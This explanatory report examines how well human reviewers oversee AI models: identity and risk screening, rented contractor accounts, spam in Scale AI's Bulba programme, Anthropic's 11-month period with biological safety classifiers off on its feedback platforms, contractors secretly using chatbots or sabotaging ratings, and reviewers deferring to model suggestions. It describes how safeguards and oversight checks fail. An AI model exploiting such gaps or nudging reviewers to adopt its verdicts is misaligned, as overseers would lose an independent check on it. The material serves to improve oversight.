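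A review that catches a fault still counts as effective if nobody acts on it. The failure comes later, when the developer discards the rating, cancels the project or leaves an escalated item undecided. Measuring that failure would require a seventh factor, the share of caught faults that lead to a correction. If the developer in the example acted on half of the 578 caught faults, there would be 289 corrections. This factor is best kept separate because hiring better reviewers would not improve it.

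## Who is doing the work: identity, screening and expertise

In the formula for effective capacity, the factor e is the share of reviews done by an eligible person using their own judgement. A developer usually sees only an account that a vendor has approved, not the person using it. That approval can blur three questions: whether the person at the keyboard is the one the vendor approved (identity), whether anybody has looked into how likely that person is to misuse access to a model (risk), and whether the person knows the field well enough to judge answers in it (expertise).

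An account can be sound in one respect and fail in another, as these invented cases show.

| Invented case | Approved person? | Screened for risk? | Knows the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor grades medical answers after a background check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The doctor lets her brother, an accountant, use the account | No | No | No |
| A copywriter with the same background check gets medical answers because marketing tasks have run out | Yes | Yes | No |
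| A chemist joins through a vendor that checks only documents and degrees | Yes | No | Yes |

A chemist may be the best grader on the project and also the person most able to misuse a model that has no safeguards. Screening reviewers for risk protects the public from those who might misuse the model, but it hardly changes how many faults reviewers catch.

Identity and expertise do change that number. The factor e can be split into

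e = i × k × j

where i is the share of reviews done by the approved person, k is the share of those in which the person knows the field, and j is the share of the remainder in which they use their own judgement. If these are 95%, 80% and 90%, e is about 68%. The invented example in the previous section had an e of 90%, and its reviewers caught 578 faults. At 68% they would catch about 440, with the same number of hours and finished tasks on the invoice.

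### What vendors check and what they can miss

To verify identity, a vendor usually asks for a photograph of a passport or another official document. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the portrait with a selfie or a short video. A match is good evidence that the document's owner took part in the check, but it does not show who logs in the following week unless the vendor repeats the comparison during the work. Sama's biometric check-in at an office in Nairobi gave stronger evidence of who was at the desk than a remote platform can.

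Images of genuine documents can also end up with people other than their owners. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes data workers who sell selfies, and some who photograph their own identification documents for money. The buyers are often unknown. A vendor that relies on still images is therefore accepting the same kind of material that people in this industry sell.

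Location checks compare the country a worker has declared with evidence such as the network address or device settings. Vendors check this because pay rates differ by region and some projects need speakers of a local variety of a language. The check shows where a connection appears to come from, so a relative using the account in the same flat would pass, and the real account holder might fail while on a trip abroad.

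Automated video interviews, in which an AI avatar questions applicants about their careers, provide some evidence of both identity and expertise. The vendor can compare the applicant's recorded face and voice with later ones, and an applicant who cannot discuss their supposed profession will probably struggle. But talking fluently about tax law is a different skill from finding a wrong figure in a long tax answer. Some applicants may have help off camera, and some competent people interview badly, especially in a second language.

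Degrees and employment records are better evidence of expertise, although they go out of date and cover broad fields. A doctorate in biology may not help someone answer a question about regulatory DNA. Vendors therefore add qualifying tests, but their value depends heavily on who applies. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a specialist project and 100 of them are real specialists. A test that passes 90% of the specialists and 10% of everyone else admits 90 specialists and 90 others, so half of the "qualified" reviewers are not specialists. If applicants may try three times, and each attempt is independent, nearly all the specialists get in along with about 244 others, and specialists make up only 29% of the pool.

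Requiring a second, different test of the same quality would leave a much better pool of 81 specialists and 9 others, but the two tests together would turn away 19 of the 100 specialists. More specialists might drop out before finishing, since qualifying tests are often unpaid and people with good jobs elsewhere have the least reason to take another one.

A vendor may admit a person who passes a test in one subject and later assign them work in another, and the reviewer may know neither subject. A reviewer without business expertise, for example, marked down the Outlier worker's business answer.

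Screening for risk uses tools such as criminal records, sanctions lists and references from employers. These work only on people who have left a record, and the quality of records varies greatly between countries. They also depend on knowing who is doing the work, because a clean result for one person gives no assurance if someone else uses the account.

### Borrowed and rented accounts

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, has investigated a trade in European data workers' accounts. In such a trade, the person who passed the vendor's checks lets somebody else work under their name, and the two share the pay.

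Differences in pay between countries explain why two people might agree to share an account. Data workers in Brazil earn less than $2 an hour on average, according to Dias, while listings for specialists on Outlier have offered $30 to $50. If the holder of a European account with access to work at $30 an hour kept half the pay and did no reviewing, the person doing the work would still earn $15 an hour, more than seven times the Brazilian average.

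The effect on quality is harder to judge. The person renting an account may be competent and excluded only because of where they live, but the vendor has never tested them. The account holder has a financial incentive to choose whoever accepts the smallest share of the earnings, and may never look at the work. Renting also defeats any screening for risk, because the vendor does not know who has access.

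The size of such a trade is hard to establish from outside. Counting offers to sell or rent accounts cannot give the share of reviews done under borrowed names, because the same account may appear in several offers, the seller may be cheating the buyer, or the vendor may close the account before the buyer reviews anything. Vendors have better evidence in their login records and failed face checks, but publishing it would reveal a weakness to their customers.

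### Scale AI's Bulba Experts

A vendor can also know who its workers are and still put the wrong people on a project. In June 2025 the journalist Sam Blum reported in the business magazine Inc. on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme to help train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's summary of the documents, the programme was supposed to consist of experts in the relevant fields. Instead, contributors flooded it with material described in the documents as spam during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. Techmeme's *Internal docs* carries Inc.'s summary, which attributes the shoddy work to unqualified independent contractors and identifies the model as Gemini.

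The documents used "spam" for several failures. One was gibberish, which a simple filter or a quick glance should catch. Another was incorrect information, which takes a second person who knows the subject to find, and the programme was short of such people. The contributors also submitted reasoning that a GPT model had written.

A few unqualified people can do disproportionate damage because careless work is fast. If one contributor in ten is a spammer who submits five times as much as each of the others, spammers produce 36% of the submissions. This matters most on platforms that pay by the task. Holding back payment until someone has checked the work makes spam less profitable, but honest specialists then wait longer for their money and may lose it if the checker makes a mistake.

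The Bulba documents are strong evidence that the label "expert" did not guarantee expertise. They are weaker evidence about the data Google received when it bought expert review, because Scale AI may have removed spam before delivery. If 30% of submissions were spam and its checkers removed nine-tenths of it without rejecting any good work, about 4% of the delivered items would be spam. If they removed only half, the share would be about 18%.

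### Anthropic's human feedback platforms

Bulba's contributors threatened the quality of the data, whereas the concern at Anthropic was what contributors could have obtained from the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the catastrophic harm its models might cause, including by helping with biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that examine the traffic to and from a model, to block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with such safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended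 conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended for internal use only. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nobody received an alert, and anyone looking for a suspicious conversation later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

These workers had been vetted by outside vendors, not by Anthropic, which acknowledged that many of the vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two levels of chemical and biological threat and covers known types of weapon. In a footnote, the company added that before April 2026 such a threat actor could probably have found a job at one of its vendors, for example in red teaming.

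Screening and classifiers are meant to back each other up. If screening let through 20% of malicious applicants and the classifiers independently missed 10% of dangerous requests, only 2% of the dangerous requests malicious applicants tried to make would get past both. For 11 months the classifiers blocked nothing on these platforms, so protection depended entirely on screening, which Anthropic now considers inadequate at many vendors.

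To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, check every message people sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though the content of a handful of conversations could be put to either harmless or harmful use.

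The review is fairly reassuring about the 62 conversations, since people read every one, but less so about red teaming. Asking for dangerous material is a red teamer's job, so a malicious person in that role would have had a ready excuse, and Anthropic names the role in a footnote as a way in. Staff read about 8% of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had hidden real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. The sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one only if about 35 had hidden misuse. Even someone who read a transcript with real misuse might not have been able to tell it from assigned work.

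Anything Sonnet 5 failed to flag is another gap. It would be most likely to miss someone who split a dangerous project into questions that each looked ordinary.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains that, on this reasoning, meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary, disputes this. Someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. People can also have access for a long time through many short conversations. The figures average about 2,660 exchanges a person, or eight a day for 11 months, although some people will have had far more and others hardly any.

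The discovery led Anthropic to correct its February risk report, which had rated the chemical and biological risk from its models as very low while the gap was still open. The company now acknowledges that the report did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed the rating to low, which Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives as "low but not negligible". Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from very low to low in August, but that was because of how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

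Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere in its systems. In April 2026, the company had already confirmed one other failure on the same platforms, in which a few vendor contractors used models without authorisation.

All the counts come from Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but has not done so. Still, the company had little to gain by exaggerating its own failure, so the existence and length of the gap are better established than the absence of misuse.

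### Should developers do the screening?

The Anthropic case suggests an argument for developers to screen reviewers themselves. It rests on four premises:

- Reviewers can have access to models or features that the public does not.
- A few of them might use that access to do serious harm.
- Vendors' screening is too weak to stop those few.
- Developers would do it better, at an acceptable cost.

The premise about access is well supported, at least for Anthropic, whose contractors could talk to models with no biological classifiers running. It does not hold for every reviewer. Someone who only rates a fixed pair of answers can extract almost nothing from the model, so they have less opportunity for harm than an ordinary user of a public chatbot.

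Evidence that some reviewers would do serious harm is much weaker. Anthropic found no clear case among 50,000 people, but this is poor evidence that nobody tried, because the gap also disabled the logging that would have recorded its use. The harm would also be so large that even a small chance of it could justify precautions.

Anthropic has admitted that many of its suppliers could not have stopped even a low-level threat. How far this applies to other developers' vendors is unknown, but there is reason to expect it, because vendors earn money by filling projects quickly, every extra check slows them down, and the harm from a misused model falls on other people. Katya, the former journalist, was in an induction for her second Mercor project within an hour of signing. Her earlier application may have covered the necessary checks, but the pace left little time for new ones.

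The weakest premise is that developers would do better. A developer does know which model each reviewer can reach, and if it uses several vendors, it could notice when someone rejected by one comes back through another. But the flag that turned off the classifiers and the risk assessment that overlooked the platforms were both Anthropic's own. thezvi is troubled less by the mistake itself than by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. A developer would also probably hire a specialist firm to examine documents and records, which would add another vendor to the chain. It might achieve as much by setting a standard in the contract, testing vendors against it, and controlling what each account can reach.

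The cost of proper checks is manageable for long projects but a more serious objection for short ones. If a check costs $50, checking 50,000 people would cost $2.5 million. Each check would equal about three hours' pay at Anthropic's stated minimum of $16 an hour for data labellers. That is a small expense for a reviewer who stays six months, but a large one if the project is cancelled after two days, as Katya's first one was. If only 10 of every 100 recruits stay, as one worker estimated for Mindrift, the developer would pay $500 in checks for each reviewer it keeps. Letting people carry a completed check from one project to the next would reduce the expense.

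A reusable check requires someone to keep the files, which strengthens the privacy objection. Workers whose facial biometrics were exposed in the Mercor breach cannot change them as they would a password. The legal position is also unsettled. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria on 27 October 2026 under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The complaints challenge the tracking and biometric checks on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

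The dispute is partly about how much workers' agreement counts when refusing means losing the work. Moving the checks from the vendor to the developer would not settle that, and it would spread sensitive data further if both kept copies. Dias notes that job listings very often give no information about the final client, so workers might also have to prove their identity to a company that will not tell them its name.

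Stricter screening would probably exclude more people in poorer countries, where official records can be harder to obtain and checks designed around European or American documents are more likely to fail. Because malicious applicants are rare, even an accurate check rejects mostly innocent people. Suppose five of 50,000 reviewers are malicious, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of the others. It would stop four malicious reviewers, and about 500 innocent ones would lose their work. Some of those 500 might look for an account to rent, which would make it harder for the vendor to know who is doing the reviewing.

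These objections are strongest against screening everyone to the same depth. If only 2,000 people needed to talk to a model without its usual safeguards, the same check would wrongly reject about 20 of them. The other 48,000 could work with classifiers running, or rate fixed answers, after a lighter identity check and a good test of their knowledge. Anyone rejected should be able to learn why and have a person review the case, since the database may be wrong.

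## Whether the judgement is the worker's own

The 90% given earlier for j, the share of qualified people's reviews that rest on their own judgement, was invented. The evidence comes from leaked guidelines, dismissed workers and experiments on crowd platforms, and it varies too widely for one number to fit every project.

### Independent judgement and how it fails

A reviewer's judgement is their own if they examine the item, reach a verdict from it and the guidelines, and report that verdict honestly. They can use help, so someone who looks up a drug dose before grading a medical answer is still judging the answer. A useful test is whether the reviewer would have noticed if the help had been wrong.

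Suppose careful reviewers pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. Four kinds of behaviour would produce something else:

- Copying: the reviewer gives the item to a chatbot and submits its choice. This is as accurate as the chatbot, possibly more than 80%, but the developer could have run the chatbot itself, and everyone who copies from the same model repeats its mistakes.
- Random clicking: the reviewer is right half the time, and the errors favour neither answer.
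- Skimming: the reviewer reads a few lines and relies on what shows at a glance, such as length or layout. Accuracy falls between 50% and 80%, and the errors favour answers that look good.
- Deliberately choosing the worse answer: a reviewer who can recognise the better answer 80% of the time and always picks the other is right only 20% of the time. This takes as much reading as honest work.

A reviewer who skims an answer may still form a view of it, in which case skimming lowers c, the share of faults caught. It lowers j only when the reviewer reads too little to form a view.

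### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

On 22 September 2026, eight days after revealing Project Lily, Cox reported that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He had obtained more internal documents and interviewed three contractors from various OpenAI projects, as well as a fourth who had trained models for several companies. The largest of the OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 people. Two of his sources worked for Mercor, and all four spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press.

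The documents ban AI for both contractors and the people who check their work. Checkers may not use AI translation or Grammarly, a writing assistant, even to write feedback. They also may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector because, according to the guidelines, these tools are unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes, and tasks finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern and not tell workers what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This also means that a worker who is wrongly suspected can't respond to the specific evidence.

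Two of the three contractors said people had been dismissed for using AI. One called it the surest way to be removed quickly and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost". Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

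The fourth contractor said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training, which a ban on AI use cannot prevent. IBTimes Australia adds that this person doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers, but felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse". Neither account ties the sabotage to an OpenAI project, and one person's story cannot show how common it is.

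Cox gives no rate of AI use, and one can't be worked out from his details. If "tons" meant 50 people in a group of 5,000, the share caught would be 1%, but the share caught depends on how hard the checkers look. Contractors also post examples on Slack and ask whether they are AI-generated, and one source said the answer is usually yes. But people post only examples that already look suspicious, and the answer is a colleague's opinion.

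### Measured rates of AI use

The measured rates come from crowd platforms, where researchers can set the task and log what workers type. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts in June 2023. They trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an older study and on summaries generated by ChatGPT, then applied it to 46 new summaries. It labelled between 33% and 46% of them as AI-written, depending on the certainty required. The keystroke logs gave the labels some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries typed without any pasting. The sample was small, so the margins of error span 20% to 61%.

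A month later the team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. They then divided another 720 workers among nine combinations of requests and obstacles. Estimated use fell from about 28% to 16% when they directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers whether they had used ChatGPT was of limited help, since only 11 of the 31 whose logs gave strong evidence of it admitted it.

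*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports the newest rates, from 250 people surveyed in the United States in July and August 2025. The survey asked multiple-choice and written questions about drones and privacy. The researchers flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, anyone who pasted something for every written question, and anyone who said they had used AI. For a five-minute survey, they flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), although everyone had an approval rating above 98% on their platform.

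These figures need some caution because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI. With only 50 people, the 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk accounts came from closely related network addresses, so a small number of people may have controlled many of them. On Prolific, the researchers flagged one of 50 people who took a survey twice as long and none of another 50 whom they had asked not to use AI, but neither difference from the original group was statistically significant.

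Other evidence shows that AI use is widespread but does not give a rate for workers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares seven surveys and finds a significantly higher share of AI-generated responses after 2022 than before. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed some written by a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases.

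None of these studies covers contractors at vendors such as Mercor or Scale AI. Those contractors often earn more, work under monitoring software and can lose a whole project, which should discourage AI use. But their tasks are also longer and harder, which should encourage it. The Bulba documents show that GPT-written reasoning reached a programme meant for experts. For simple preference comparisons, clicking at random is quicker than consulting a chatbot, so a low rate of AI use on those tasks would not prove that workers were reading the answers.

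### Why detectors are weak grounds for dismissal

As with screening for malicious applicants, the rarer the offence, the larger the share of an AI-text detector's flags that fall on innocent people. Suppose 1,000 contractors each submit one written answer and 80 of them used a chatbot. A detector that catches 60% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would flag 48 chatbot users and 46 innocent people. If only 20 had used a chatbot, it would flag 12 chatbot users and 49 innocent people.

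The 60% detection rate matches a small test by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023, in which GPTZero recognised six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The 5% false-flag rate is an assumption, and newer detectors may improve on both rates. But even a low rate of false flags adds up when a vendor checks every task. At 1% per task, someone who honestly completes 50 tasks has about a 40% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent.

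A detector built for one task can be much more accurate. The classifier in the 2023 study was right 99% of the time on test summaries, but it was trained on known human-written summaries of the same abstracts. A vendor starting a new project has no such examples to train a detector on.

Human checkers also make mistakes. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters read the written answers for signs of AI. They passed 11 people who had admitted using AI or been flagged by the logs, and suspected 6 others whom neither check had identified. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), however, concludes that these users are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text. Its annotators read whole articles, with an estimated six to eight hours for a batch of 60, whereas a checker on a data project may see only two sentences explaining why one answer is better.

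Quick work is not a dependable sign of AI use either. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Writing style can also mislead, because people who talk to chatbots every day may pick up their vocabulary. Even so, among the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed AI responses, 64% cited an AI-like writing style and only five had used a detector. About 39% had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers.

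Logs of copying and pasting are better evidence than style, but they won't reveal every kind of AI use. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin used a survey to test browser agents, AI programs that operate web pages for a user. Anthropic's Claude agent filled in the survey without producing any of the usual paste or keyboard events. When the survey asked for answers from real people, Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts. Google's Gemini agent refused every version of the survey.

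Preference comparisons leave no prose to examine at all. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose looking at what workers' answers have in common beyond what a model would have said. The buyer first has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by its answer. Within each group, a worker's score is

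score = agreement with a colleague on the same question − agreement across different questions

Suppose the model prefers answer A in a set of comparisons, and careful people prefer B in 30% of them. Two careful reviewers who always recognise the better answer agree every time on the same question. On different questions they agree by chance 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so each scores 0.42 (1 − 0.58). A reviewer who copies the model always chooses A. They agree with a careful reviewer 70% of the time whether or not the questions match, so they score zero. A reviewer who clicks at random also scores zero, and one who always chooses the worse answer scores −0.42.

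Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it performed better across mixed groups than the alternatives they tried. It works best when the buyer's model resembles the one workers are using. It is less dependable against a worker who blends their own judgement with a model's answer. It also works less well when careful people nearly always agree with the model, because an honest reviewer then scores about as low as a copier. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a worker's answers, for instance by asking them to explain a few choices, before dismissing them.

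### When a shortcut pays

A worker paid by the task gains time from a shortcut and risks losing future work. Considering only the money, the shortcut pays when

s × w > p × L

where s is the number of hours saved, w is what an hour is worth to the worker, p is the chance that the vendor catches this shortcut, and L is the income lost if it does. The summaries in the first Mechanical Turk study paid $1 and took about four minutes, or $15 an hour. If a chatbot cut that to one minute, the worker would save 75 cents' worth of time. With $100 of future income at stake, the shortcut would pay unless the vendor caught at least one in 133.

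Suppose a reviewer on a longer project has 40 hours of work left. Each task takes half an hour and pays $10. A chatbot cuts the time per task by two-thirds, and the reviewer can fill the saved time with other tasks. Each row below changes one part of this example.

| Invented case | Gain per shortcut | Income lost if caught | Catch rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, $20 an hour | $6.67 | $800 | 1 in 120 |
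| Pay doubles to $40 an hour | $13.33 | $1,600 | 1 in 120 |
| Each task takes two hours | $26.67 | $800 | 1 in 30 |
| Only 10 hours of work remain | $6.67 | $200 | 1 in 30 |
| Contract with 520 hours left | $6.67 | $10,400 | 1 in 1,560 |
| Pay by the hour, honestly logged | $0 | $800 | No gain to remove |

Doubling the pay changes nothing here because it raises the gain and the loss equally. Higher pay deters shortcuts when it exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere. Someone who could immediately find other work at $20 an hour would lose nothing if dismissed from a project paying the same rate, but would lose $800 over 40 hours if the project paid $40 an hour.

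Workers gain more from each shortcut on a longer task, though the vendor has fewer tasks to check and more material in each. Hourly pay removes the financial gain only if workers log their time honestly. Otherwise they can let a chatbot finish a half-hour task in ten minutes, log the full half hour and rest for the other twenty minutes.

Secure contracts make the largest difference in the table. Mercor's contracts often end without warning, as Tangermann notes in Futurism, so a contractor there may not expect much future income from staying honest. A vendor that cannot offer secure work could achieve part of the effect by giving reliable workers priority on its next project.

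False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If the vendor catches 5% of shortcuts but also dismisses people over 4.5% of honest tasks, taking a shortcut raises the risk of dismissal by only half a percentage point. In the original case, that extra risk costs the worker $4, less than the $6.67 gained from the shortcut.

Money explains only part of the behaviour. The people Xu and Malkin flagged were no faster than the rest, so some may have wanted to save effort rather than time. A worker who finds the job pointless, as Cox's dismissed contractor did, may take a shortcut even when it is not worth the risk financially.

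### Is a review with AI help still human oversight?

One argument for a complete ban is that a review done with AI help is not human oversight. It has three premises:

- Oversight requires a check that can find the model wrong.
- A reviewer who gets help from a model tends to adopt its verdict.
- An adopted verdict adds nothing to the check that the helping model could have done alone.

The premise about what oversight requires is hard to dispute. The premise about adopted verdicts is also sound if the reviewer does no checking, and the problem is worse when the helper shares the weaknesses of the model under review. Most of the disagreement is about how readily reviewers adopt the verdicts they see.

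*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides strong evidence that a language model's suggestions influence the labels people choose. Its 410 annotators labelled quotations from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. A majority of the unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were presented. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided, and 38% when the screen highlighted the labels in advance.

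GPT-4's suggestions saved no time, although annotators felt more confident with them. The suggestions also distorted the measurement of the model's performance. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Because the labels were a matter of interpretation, the experiment cannot establish that the assisted labels were worse, but they clearly could not serve as an independent test of GPT-4.

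People also miss errors in suggestions when the task has a right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error meant understanding the rules for what counted, they caught only 31%.

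Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment shows which errors assisted reviewers miss, but not whether unaided reviewers would have done better.

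Model assistance can also help reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI test on contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT, who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python. OpenAI gave some of them a list of possible faults written by CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments when they disagreed with them. Their final reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

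In the same experiment, teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters, working independently and without its help, had marked "flawless".

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people and an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for just those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

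The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance on new groups of raters. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

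It may also matter whether reviewers see the model's labels before or after making their own judgement. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying what speakers reveal about themselves, saw the model's labels only after recording their own. The model's labels still included examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This order keeps the reviewer's first judgement independent, even if the reviewer later changes it.

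The claim is therefore too broad. Reviewers who see the model's verdict first often adopt it, and calling that human oversight would be misleading. Reviewers who see evidence, or who commit to their own verdict before seeing the model's, can still decide that the model's is wrong. Another Google DeepMind publication, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends AI assistance for human raters but warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it.

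### Recorded help and concealed substitution

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the helping model and knew what each person had seen. A contractor who secretly pastes a task into a chatbot may get equally good advice, but the developer doesn't know which model gave the advice or which ratings it affected. The developer therefore cannot remove those ratings or check whether the contractor ever disagrees with the chatbot. On a project like Lily, the contractor might also be passing a user's private conversation to another company.

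Work can look better when workers secretly use AI to do it. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, and were much more alike. They might have pleased a buyer who wanted good summaries, but they would have been the wrong data for one who wanted to know how people summarise. A developer buying preference ratings is like the second buyer, because the developer wants to learn what people prefer.

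The same study warns against treating every use of a language model as cheating. A reviewer who reads two answers, chooses one and uses Grammarly to tidy the explanation has still made an independent choice. The guidelines that Cox obtained forbid checkers from doing this, as well as from handing over the whole review. A complete ban is simple to state and keeps chatbot prose out of the data, but it gives people who only wanted help with their grammar a reason to hide that they used a tool.

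Technical obstacles to chatbot use have side effects, and they do not ensure that workers do the thinking themselves. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of them of using AI. In addition, 29.4% of the responses were of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

A developer that lets reviewers use a model's help can test whether they still make their own judgements. It can record each reviewer's verdict before the help appears, log any change afterwards, and occasionally plant a wrong suggestion that a sound item is faulty or a faulty one is sound. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faults unaided but accepts 60% of the planted suggestions. That reviewer may finish plenty of tasks but would probably leave most of the model's errors uncorrected. If the reviewer accepts only 10%, the developer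 can reasonably count the assisted reviews towards effective capacity.

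## How the quality of review is measured

Planting a wrong suggestion tests a reviewer because the person who planted it knows the right answer. Vendors use the same idea in ordinary review and combine it with repeated items, agreement scores, audits, activity logs and automatic checks. They need several measures because a shortcut that fails one can pass another. For example, a reviewer who always picks the longer of two answers will judge repeated items consistently but can still get planted items wrong.

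### Gold tasks

A gold task is an item whose right answer the tester already knows, mixed into the reviewer's work without being marked as a test. If a reviewer gets 90% of the gold tasks right, the tester assumes roughly the same accuracy on similar items.

Luck strongly affects a reviewer's score when there are only a few gold tasks. If there are ten tasks with two choices each, a pass mark of eight would admit about 5.5% of people who click at random and fail about a third of reviewers who are right 80% of the time. With 20 tasks and a pass mark of 14, nearly 6% of random clickers still pass, but only 9% of those competent reviewers fail. If one item in 20 is a gold task and a reviewer completes 12 items an hour, reaching 20 gold tasks takes about 33 hours of work, while Katya's first project at Mercor lasted two days.

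Preference comparisons make poor gold tasks when people can reasonably prefer either answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold task needs a clear answer and must look like the other items. They chose the comparisons that a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six datasets, the model's choices for the most certain tenth matched the recorded human preferences more than 90% of the time.

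The researchers then tested two kinds of gold task on 90 people recruited through Prolific. One kind was a disguised comparison chosen by the reward model, and the other, a method taken from surveys, was an instruction to select a particular option. People who got every gold task right were more accurate on the remaining items than people who missed at least one, and the gap was wider with the disguised tasks.

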